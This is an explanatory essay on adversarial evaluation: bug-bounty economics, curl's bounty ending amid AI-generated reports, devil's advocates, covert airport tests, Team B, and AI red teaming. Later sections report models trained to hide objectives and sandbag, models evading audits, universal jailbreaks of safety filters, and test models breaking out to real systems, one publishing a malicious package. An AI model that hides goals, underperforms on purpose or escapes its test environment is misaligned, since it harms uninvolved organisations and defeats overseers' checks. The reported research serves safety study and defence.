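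Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, compared HackerOne with Wooyun, a Chinese platform, and found large and growing communities of bug hunters on both. Organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports, but the number of reports was falling at a considerable number of organisations. An earlier Penn State study of Wooyun had found that a larger and more varied crowd reported more kinds of flaw. Peters (2015), in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, relays that study's advice that attracting newcomers matters as much as rewarding veterans.

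Maillart and colleagues measured how returns fall in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme finds flaws in its tenth week at about 40% of its first-week rate, and after a year at about 20%. An individual's prospects within one programme worsen faster. The chance of finding a kth flaw fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for finding k flaws grew only as k^1.40, so the expected payoff shrank as k^−0.45. By the tenth flaw, it is about a third of its starting value, before accounting for the time and effort of searching.

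Bug hunters tend to move to new programmes. In months when HackerOne launched one, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports. Adding hunters works better than keeping the same ones, because twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each hunter having a particular mix of skills, which soon stops turning up new flaws in a given piece of software.

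This makes it hard to tell why a programme receives few reports. The software may have few flaws left, or the people who could find them may have gone to look at something newer.

### When a hunter files a report

A hunter who suspects a flaw has to decide whether to report it. Let r be the prize, k the cost of writing and filing a report, c the penalty if the triage team rejects it, and q the probability that the team upholds it. Filing pays on average when

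qr − (1 − q)c − k > 0, which is the same as q > (c + k) / (r + c).

With a prize of $5,000, a filing cost of $50 and no penalty for rejected reports, an evaluator profits on average from filing any report with more than a 1% chance of being accepted (50/5,000). A $500 penalty raises that threshold to 10% (550/5,500).

| Prize r | Filing cost k | Penalty c | File if q is above | Rejections per accepted report at that threshold |
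|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $0 | 1% | 99 |
| $5,000 | $50 | $500 | 10% | 9 |
| $5,000 | $1 | $0 | 0.02% | 4,999 |
| $5,000 | $1 | $500 | 9.1% | 10 |
| $500 | $50 | $500 | 55% | 0.8 |

When filing a report costs almost nothing and rejection carries no penalty, nearly any guess is worth sending. If rejection carries a $500 penalty, the filing cost has little effect on which guesses are worth sending.

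The probability q is the chance that a report is accepted, which can be very different from the chance that the flaw is real. Suppose a hunter has a polished false report that tired triagers would accept 12% of the time, and a report of a real but hard-to-demonstrate flaw that they would accept only 5% of the time. With the $500 penalty, she files the false report and withholds the real one. Triagers can also reject a report of a real flaw because someone else reported it first.

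The formula leaves out the cost of the search because the hunter has already spent that time when she decides whether to file. If a careful search takes $2,000 of her time and has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, and triagers accept 90% of the resulting reports, she expects to earn only about $1,320 from it with the $500 penalty, so she doesn't start. She would need a prize of about $7,500 to break even. But a prize that large would make a guess worth filing at about a 7% chance of acceptance, down from 10%, which would encourage careless reports.

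Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* (2026) says that the volunteers who triage reports to curl spent between half an hour and three hours dismissing each false one. If a report is worth sending at a 1% chance of success, a hunter can profitably send 99 false reports for each one that succeeds, and these would take the volunteers about 50 to 300 hours to dismiss.

### How curl came to end its bounty

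curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. They started a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. During 2025 reports that people had generated with language models, and often not checked, began to swamp them, and Clubic puts the share of that year's submissions that proved exploitable at only 5%. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and the total for the year so far reached twenty. Some described ordinary bugs, but none described a vulnerability, as ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) recounts. Stenberg announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that month, and the programme stopped on 31 January.

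In terms of the formula, language models had cut k from hours of work to a few seconds, and the maintainers responded by setting the cash part of r to zero. Stenberg hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without pay, and they did. In March the maintainers went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, still without rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at or above the 2024 level. Almost every report showed signs of AI assistance.

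The reports may have improved because the tools did, and not only because the bounty ended. Stenberg gave better tools as the main reason in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, since HackerOne had changed almost nothing and other projects saw the same improvement. Even before the bounty closed, he knew of more than a hundred good reports that people had produced with AI help. Still, the episode shows that researchers will report flaws in well-known software for credit or out of goodwill, so r includes rewards other than cash.

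### Remedies

Other programmes have tried to change other terms of the formula. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now asks researchers for a working proof of concept and has told them that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. According to Clubic, Google tightened its rules for open-source software earlier in 2026 by requiring either a reproduction through its own testing service or a fix that the project had already accepted. Both requirements raise k for people who are guessing but add little work for someone who has found a real flaw.

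Raising c is harder, because few hunters would put down a deposit. The usual penalty is a loss of reputation on the platform, and the Node.js project has introduced a minimum HackerOne Signal, a score based on a reporter's past submissions. But a hunter with no record has no reputation to lose, and he can open a new account, much as pseudonymous short sellers dropped a discredited name. Stenberg has tried public ridicule, and one of the people he named told him that it had ruined their professional life. This penalty can be severe, and nobody adjusts it to fit the offense.

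GitHub also restricted entry. Since 27 July 2026 it has run a public programme with lower rewards and an invitation-only one that pays researchers about three to four times as much per report, according to TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). This should reduce the number of AI-generated reports, but Maillart and colleagues would object that it concentrates the money on people who have already found the flaws their particular skills can uncover.

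Several programmes have stopped. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused its payments, and Node.js paused its own rewards as a result, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, and promised an update in early 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Intel also suspended its bounty, which had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, without confirming why.

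Google's complaint seems to conflict with what Stenberg wrote three weeks later in *ignore the slop* (2026), that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. One possible reason is that Google was still offering between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw, according to 24tv.ua's *Пользователи сами виноваты* (2026), while curl offered nothing, so a weak guess was worth sending only to Google. Another is that "not valid" may include accurate reports of harmless bugs. More than four in five curl reports still fail to establish a vulnerability, so a company that pays only for vulnerabilities could describe the same mix of reports in Google's words.

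### When the finders are good

For most of their history, bounties paid for scarce skill, but in 2026 much of that skill became easy to obtain. Stenberg notes that building a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two", so requiring one no longer keeps many people out, although it still lets a triager check whether the flaw exists. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft repaired 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September.

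At curl, the burden shifted to the maintainers. By May they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). Each report took hours or days to assess, and good ones took longer than bad ones. Several people running the same tools would find the same flaw. According to Stenberg's blog, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July and called this possibly their best decision in a long while. Their October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious.

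The clearest test of an automated finder came in November, after the maintainers had enrolled in a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in one message. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts: 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The scanner's accuracy depends on whether the judge counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had recently become stricter about calling a minor flaw a vulnerability.

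Nobody pays Anthropic's scanner per flaw, so the five vulnerabilities it found are little evidence that opposed incentives work. They suggest that rewards for searching matter less when a tool can search without tiring than they did when people had to search in their own time.

The cost of judging reports has not fallen as fast as the cost of producing them. Stenberg's talk included an example from Contrast Security, a vendor with an interest in the point. A scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each. At about nine cents per finding, with a $5,000 prize and no penalty, a hunter could profit on average by submitting anything with one chance in 56,000 of success. Repairs are slow too. Researchers at 1Password found that about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Before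 its pause, the Internet Bug Bounty had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and only 20% on repairing them, which made sense while finding them was the hard part.

### Bounties on AI models

AI companies now also pay outsiders to find faults in their models. Anthropic used a bounty to test its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons. In the first programme, reported in January 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the reward of up to $15,000, but that version of the filters also blocked a great many harmless requests.

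In February 2025 Anthropic put a less restrictive version of the filter online for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of searching, and most participants earned nothing. The two versions differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but the second search showed within weeks that the failure of the first did not prove that such filters hold. Anthropic opened another programme in May, with rewards of up to $25,000.

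In August 2025, OpenAI ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The topics included deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and behaving differently during an evaluation. Each team could submit at most five findings, and a panel of experts scored them on criteria including severity, novelty and reproducibility. The limit worked like a penalty for guessing, since each guess used up a place that could have gone to a better finding. It also kept the panel's work manageable, which an open-ended bounty could not have done because judging was so slow.

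In March 2026 OpenAI opened a standing Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and harm that an ordinary security bounty would not cover, such as hidden text that takes control of a user's AI agent. Testers must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, and general jailbreaks are out of scope. These rules make triage quick. A behaviour that occurs half the time has a 97% chance of appearing in five attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations is far below OpenAI's threshold and would take about 3,000 attempts to see with 95% confidence, but a model that holds a million conversations a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

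### Which deceptions could qualify

A bounty can easily pay for a deception that a triager can check in one sitting. If a model invents a court case, or reports that it ran a test when the log shows that it didn't, the hunter can submit the prompt and the record. The triager doesn't have to decide whether the model intended to mislead.

Detecting subtler deception takes statistics. Suppose a model recommends its developer's product 50% of the time in general and 60% of the time when the user seems unlikely to compare prices. No single conversation would prove this, but a hunter could submit both sets of prompts and the triager could rerun them. About 385 runs per set would detect a difference of that size 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. This is cheap to automate if software can recognise a recommendation. The triager has to use fresh runs, because a hunter who tries many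 comparisons will find some false positives, as the researchers who reused the short-selling pilot probably did. Sandbagging could qualify for a bounty in the same way if the model scores well on a test until someone tells it that a high score will lead to restrictions.

Slow deception is much harder to submit for a bounty. If an assistant gradually steers a manager toward a bad decision over six months, the hunter can hand over the transcript, but the triager can't rerun those six months, and the manager's own choices helped produce the result. A simulated manager would make the experiment repeatable, though the company could reasonably object that real managers behave differently.

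Bounties are least suited to answers whose quality nobody can establish, such as a legal strategy or a ten-year forecast. A hunter might be right that the answer is misleading but have no test for a triager to run. The triager would then have to judge the answer himself, and q would depend on how well the hunter writes.

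## Red teams and devil's advocates

Unlike a bounty hunter, an assigned opponent attacks because someone has told her to, and the organisation she is testing usually pays her salary. Some are devil's advocates, who argue against a plan their colleagues favour. Others form red teams, which play the enemy and try to get past an organisation's defences.

In 1587 the Catholic Church made it one official's job to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that all the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished this post, known as the devil's advocate, in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to make the case against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the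 Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that his criticism still improved the scrutiny of the evidence. Hitchens plainly meant what he said, unlike an official doing his job, and Nemeth has run experiments on whether that matters.

### Experiments on devil's advocates

A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, as summarised by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Nemeth later asked whether a devil's advocate is as useful as someone who really disagrees.

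In her first experiment, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose an award for the victim's pain and suffering from eight ranges, the lowest being $1 to $75,000 and the highest more than $525,000. Everyone began below $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three actually came from a program. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. When he argued for a high award, the participant was told either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

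Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

Devil's advocates may be less effective than sincere dissenters because nobody knows what they really believe. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), using a management problem that groups discussed for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. She was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to oppose her script, or known to match it. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions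 than any of the devil's advocates, even the one known to agree with her script. It made no difference which kind of devil's advocate a group had.

Nemeth's explanation is that people can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they engage with that person differently. The closest substitute she has suggested, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is to spend several days writing out why one's own decision is wrong and then face questions about it.

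These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, and neither problem had a known right answer. The objections were scripted, so nobody had to look for flaws. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people react to an appointed critic, but weak evidence about whether that critic finds flaws others miss. A critic's sincerity should matter most when she has only arguments to offer, and much less when she can demonstrate the flaw, for example by carrying a gun through a security checkpoint and showing it to the person in charge.

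### Covert tests at American airports

In 2015 auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security tested airport checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by sending undercover investigators through as passengers. The investigators smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through in 95% of trials, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report. Government officials confirmed the results to CNN, and CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) gives the count as 67 of 70.

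Each item was a seeded flaw, a known flaw planted to measure whether evaluators find it. The auditors knew everything they had carried to the checkpoint, so they could calculate a detection rate, which the researchers who counted corporate frauds could not. The rate is imprecise because there were only 70 trials, but three detections would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 12%.

The official results are secret, and the public accounts differ somewhat. ABC described dozens of airports and teams "setting out to beat the system". Roth (2015), in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as the department's inspector general, described eight airports and auditors without any special knowledge or training. If he was describing the same tests, as seems likely, the screeners failed against testers with no special training. The results were consistent across every airport. Roth blamed the equipment,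 the procedures and human error, and said his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing".

The TSA already knew this. It ran its own covert tests, and Roth told a House committee that their results were very similar, according to Defense Daily. His office had also tested the screening of checked baggage in 2014 and found no improvement since 2009, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million in between. The agency's own testers had apparently done their job, but their findings had led to little change.

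In 2015, the results reached a different audience. Within 24 hours of receiving preliminary findings, the secretary of homeland security summoned the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the deficiencies. The agency's acting director also lost his job over the disclosure in June, according to The Washington Times (2015). The TSA then drew up a plan to improve its technology, staff and procedures, which Roth considered appropriate.

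In *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, Bumgardner (2019) told Congress that the TSA had carried out the one recommendation from the 2015 tests. But when auditors returned to checkpoints at 20 airports for a 2017 report, they again found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures. The TSA had completed one of their eight recommendations by June 2019. All six recommendations from another round of tests, on access to the secure areas of nine airports, were still open. Because the later results are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the 4% detection rate has improved, or by how much.

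The auditors had no financial stake in finding holes, but they were independent of the TSA and had an exact record of what they had carried. The judge needed no expertise to see that a mock bomb had got through the checkpoint. So an assigned opponent can be very good at exposing a flaw, but getting it fixed depends on the people who receive the report.

### Team B

In 1976 the US government appointed critics to challenge its intelligence agencies' annual joint estimate of the Soviet Union's strategic weapons and intentions, which was hard to check. A board that advised the president on intelligence believed that these estimates had been underrating the progress of Soviet weapons, and proposed that outside experts examine the same data to see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush,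 agreed to it.

The outsiders, known as Team B, formed three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later investigated how the exercise had worked, without trying to judge whose estimates were correct. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), describes a real exchange on the technical questions, where the outsiders "clearly made a constructive contribution", but little on Soviet objectives. The objectives panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, and the committee concluded that this had predetermined the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the current one, and somebody leaked garbled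 details to the press.

Senator Gary Hart, a member of the committee, went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies were already allowed to dissent from an estimate and often did.

The panel credited the Soviet Union with a large and expanding economy when growth was already stalling. *Team B*, an online history of the episode, quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff's verdict that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong". According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, the historian Anne Hessing Cahn found that some of the CIA estimates that the panel attacked as too low, notably those of military spending, were too high.

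Team B still has defenders. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, credits the report with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. It argues that the panel exposed bad habits, such as mirror-imaging (assuming that an adversary thinks as you do) and looking at each weapons programme in isolation, and that some of these habits persist. This defence is compatible with Garthoff's verdict, because Team B could have been right about the CIA's methods and still reached the wrong conclusions. The Senate committee also thought outside review was legitimate and wanted it to continue, with panels that represented a broader range of views.

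Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes errors in both directions in the earlier estimates. In the early and middle 1950s the agencies underestimated Soviet military manpower and the medium bomber force. Over the same decade they projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, apart from some 50 that served as tankers. In December 1957 they predicted up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number that year was four. Given mistakes of this size, it was sensible to bring in outside critics, but there was no good reason to appoint only critics who expected to find the threat understated.

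In the economists' model of advocates, the judge hires one for each side. Team B's third panel was a single advocate, and the agencies, which held a range of views, had to play the opposing side. The dispute over the number of missiles had ended in 1961, mainly because satellites photographed the launch sites. Satellites couldn't photograph Soviet intentions, so readers, who were in the judge's position, had little to go on except the reputations of the people arguing.

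### Red teaming an AI model

Red teams now also test AI models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, describes red teaming as deliberately taking an opponent's point of view to test assumptions and expose hidden risks. For a language model, the developer first chooses which behaviours to test for, such as giving instructions for making weapons or lying to users. Testers then get access to the model, sometimes through the chat window customers use and sometimes with tools for examining its internal workings. They write requests designed to bring out the bad behaviour, often over many turns, and increasingly use other models to write them. Someone decides which responses count as failures, and the developer may retrain the model or add a filter.

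In their 2024 review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues found that exercises differed in their purpose (which was often vague), what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened to the findings. They warned that red teaming could become "security theater". If one developer has five contractors test a model through a chat window for a weekend and another gives 50 specialists three months, both can report that red teaming found no serious problems.

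Weedon raised similar doubts a year later about OpenAI's contest on Kaggle. She asked who decides what counts as evidence, which risks the company considers worth fixing, and whether findings lead to changes or only to documentation. The 2024 criticism still largely applies on those points. There has been more progress on the narrower question of how good the testers are, which researchers have begun to measure by planting flaws, as the airport auditors did.

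### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an influential early one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). To plant a hidden objective, they taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that it had not been rewarded for exploiting. It had in effect learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models like, whether or not users would want it, which is close to the worry about approval training.

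Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and they uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model queries, which is usually all that outsiders can do, and it failed.

One weakness of the game was that every team examined a model with something wrong with it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added sound models, so that a team could be wrong to suspect a model. Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, could make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of about the same size had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbagging models, and another 80 in a second phase in which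 it could also train the models further. A referee judged its answers and evidence.

| | Sandbagging models flagged (of 2) | Sound models flagged (of 3) | Models classified correctly (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second phase, with training allowed | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A coin toss for each model would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the blue team said it was confident that only one of the models was fit for release, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, the team identified this model as a sandbagger but dropped its correct suspicion of the other.

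The blue team had too much conflicting evidence and couldn't tell which of its own methods to trust. The method that worked best was briefly training a model on a correct answer, which brought back the abilities that both sandbaggers had been hiding. But this sometimes improved sound models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team could have caught the second sandbagger and cleared one more sound model with time to use the method more widely.

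The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't give reliable detection rates. The red team also set out to fool its opponents, which makes the game closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to one where a flaw arises by accident in training. Still, the blue team's specialists knew exactly what kind of flaw to look for, and they did worse than chance.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got firmer numbers in *AuditBench* by automating the searchers. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in four different ways each. This gave 56 models, all trained not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and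 in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write a varied set of prompts.

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. When the agent could only chat with the models, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17. When it also had records of conversations that a separate auditing program had held with the models, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. This resembles the finding from bug bounties that people with different skills find different flaws, and it suggests that using several kinds of searcher is better than giving the best one more time. Models that had learned a behaviour from written descriptions were also much easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples.

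Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes underused them, sometimes couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, and sometimes had the evidence but drew no conclusion from it.

A detection rate lets us estimate how much passing an audit lowers the risk that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that one model in ten has one, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never accuses a sound model. A model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of hiding something, about half the original risk. If the audit finds the behaviour only 35.5% of the time, the chance is 6.7%, about a third lower than the original risk. Assuming no false accusations is generous. The agent had ten guesses per run and none of the 56 models was sound, so its success rates don't measure how often it would accuse a sound model. In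 the sandbagging game, sound models were accused most of the time.

The rates also apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A mock bomb resembles a real one in the ways a scanner detects, but it is less clear that a model trained to misbehave resembles one that has come to deceive its developers for reasons of its own. Smith and colleagues consider planted examples promising but insufficient. They argue that a model with a planted trigger may only be carrying out a conditioned response, and that a model told to act deceptively may only be playing a role. A detector could perform perfectly on either and miss strategic deception, or fail on either and still catch it. The objection is weaker for flaws that don't depend on motive, such as a fabricated citation.

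### When tests reach real systems

Red teaming also carries a risk for people uninvolved in the test. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers let it try, normally in a closed environment with invented targets. In 2026, several of these environments turned out not to be closed.

According to an SC Media commentary, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests that summer and found three cases in which models working in an outside firm's test environment had reached real systems. In one, a model solved its exercise by publishing a malicious software package in a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything until it contacted them.

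OpenAI disclosed a similar case with Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. The invented name of its target happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular later said that one fault in a single test scenario had caused all the cases its customers had made public. It repaired the fault and notified those affected.

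Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, which would be an excellent record for most kinds of testing, but a single fault in a shared environment can affect every customer who uses it. The commentary argues that testers should keep a dated record of the exact set-up behind each run, so that customers can later check whether their tests used a faulty one. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer, but they got out of an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, so a correct configuration would not have been enough to stop them.

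## AI critics trained to find faults

A red team can spend weeks on one model, but it can't read every answer that a developer uses in approval training, so developers have tried to automate the reviewer. A critic model is a language model that receives a question and an answer and writes an objection, for example that a program crashes when its input is empty. Developers score each objection by whether a judge finds it useful or whether it identifies a flaw planted in the answer, and they train the model to write objections that score highly.

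The score used to train a critic model takes the place of a bounty, which gives a human hunter a reason to use skills she already has. But training on the score also changes what the model can do, so the model's incentive and expertise are hard to separate.

### Critics that helped people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early critic. It learned by imitating human critiques and was not rewarded for finding flaws. The same model wrote summaries of one aspect of a text and criticised them.

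In the main experiment, participants listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some of them also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. Participants found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

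The people who wrote the misleading summaries also checked the reviewers' other objections. They judged 71% valid when reviewers had the critic's help and 73% when they didn't, so the critic did not make reviewers noticeably more gullible. But reviewers wrote more objections with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Reviewers with help also gave the model's own summaries lower ratings, an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without help, and criticised 78% of them, up from 54%. A developer who used the unaided ratings for approval training would have rewarded many flaws that the model itself could point out.

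### Bugs planted for a critic to find

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) added a reward to the critic's training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to imitate these rankings and used it to train the critic, CriticGPT.

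The planted bugs helped the contractors judge critiques. When a program had no known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of 50 minutes per program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. This second set favours the humans because it contains only bugs that a person had already caught.

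McAleese and colleagues also came close to a test in which only the reward changes, a kind of test that is missing for human reviewers. They started two models from the same checkpoint and gave them similar amounts of further training, one on ratings of critiques and the other on ordinary ChatGPT ratings. The model trained on critique ratings caught more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims. The training examples also differed, so practice at reviewing code may explain part of the gain.

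The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic objected to an answer, a second reviewer rated it after seeing the objection. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and some reviewers may have accepted mistaken objections.

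On hard competition problems, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run either one. Giving them a critique of each program did not significantly help. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such problems, but the researchers gave the critic only one attempt at each.

### Catching more and inventing more

In one published example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir, and the function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a similarly named folder, such as /safedir2, would also pass, but it then exaggerated the seriousness of other issues in the same program.

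McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims is more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a nitpick. Models produced invented bugs and nitpicks much more often than human reviewers did, although CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT.

The researchers let the user choose how strongly to favor critiques with more objections. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest s + λn, where s is the reward model's score, n is the number of code passages the critique objects to, and λ is a number the user sets. If one critique scores 1.0 with two objections and another scores 0.4 with five, the method picks the first when λ is 0.1 (1.2 against 0.9) and the second when λ is 0.3 (1.9 against 1.6). The values of λ they tried gave between two and five objections on average, and changing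 λ required no retraining. They did not know which value would be best for approval training, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each.

Teams of a person and a critic did better than any of these settings. Contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, often deleted comments and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than those of people working alone.

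A critic that reports more faults does not always find more of the real ones. *VeriPhy* (2026) includes a test of a critic that looks for physical mistakes in clips from world models, which simulate how a scene unfolds. The researchers gave the critic written lessons drawn from earlier clips and counted how many of 502 known flaws it found.

| Lessons given to the critic | Claims per clip | Known flaws found (of 502) |
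|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 340 |
| 8 | 15.1 | 375 |
| 13 | 16.0 | 377 |
| 19 | 16.1 | 374 |
| 33 | 16.7 | 375 |

The first eight lessons helped, but the next 25 led the critic to make more claims without increasing the number of listed flaws it found. Some of the extra claims may have been true, since the count covers only flaws that were already on the list, but someone would have to read them all to find out. The later lessons did change which flaws the critic found. The versions with 8 and 33 lessons each caught 36 flaws that the other missed, and together they found 411.

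### Automated code review in daily use

At OpenAI, a critic now reviews every pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some detections to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making when

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0, which is the same as p > (V + F) / (S + F).

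Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the burden of checking it, and F is the harm from a false alarm. If catching a bug saves an hour, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the critic should comment when p is above 37.5%. If catching the bug saves only 15 minutes, p should be at least 86%. The bounty hunter's reporting threshold has the same form, but the critic's mistakes harm the reader, so the developers have to build the threshold into the critic.

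The reviewer can also search the whole code base and run programs, which CriticGPT could not do. With these abilities, an earlier model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms in tests. By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

That figure measures upheld claims, and it could be too high or too low. An author may ignore a correct comment, or may accept a mistaken one because an AI assistant offers to make the change. To measure the false-alarm rate, someone would have to establish which changes were sound.

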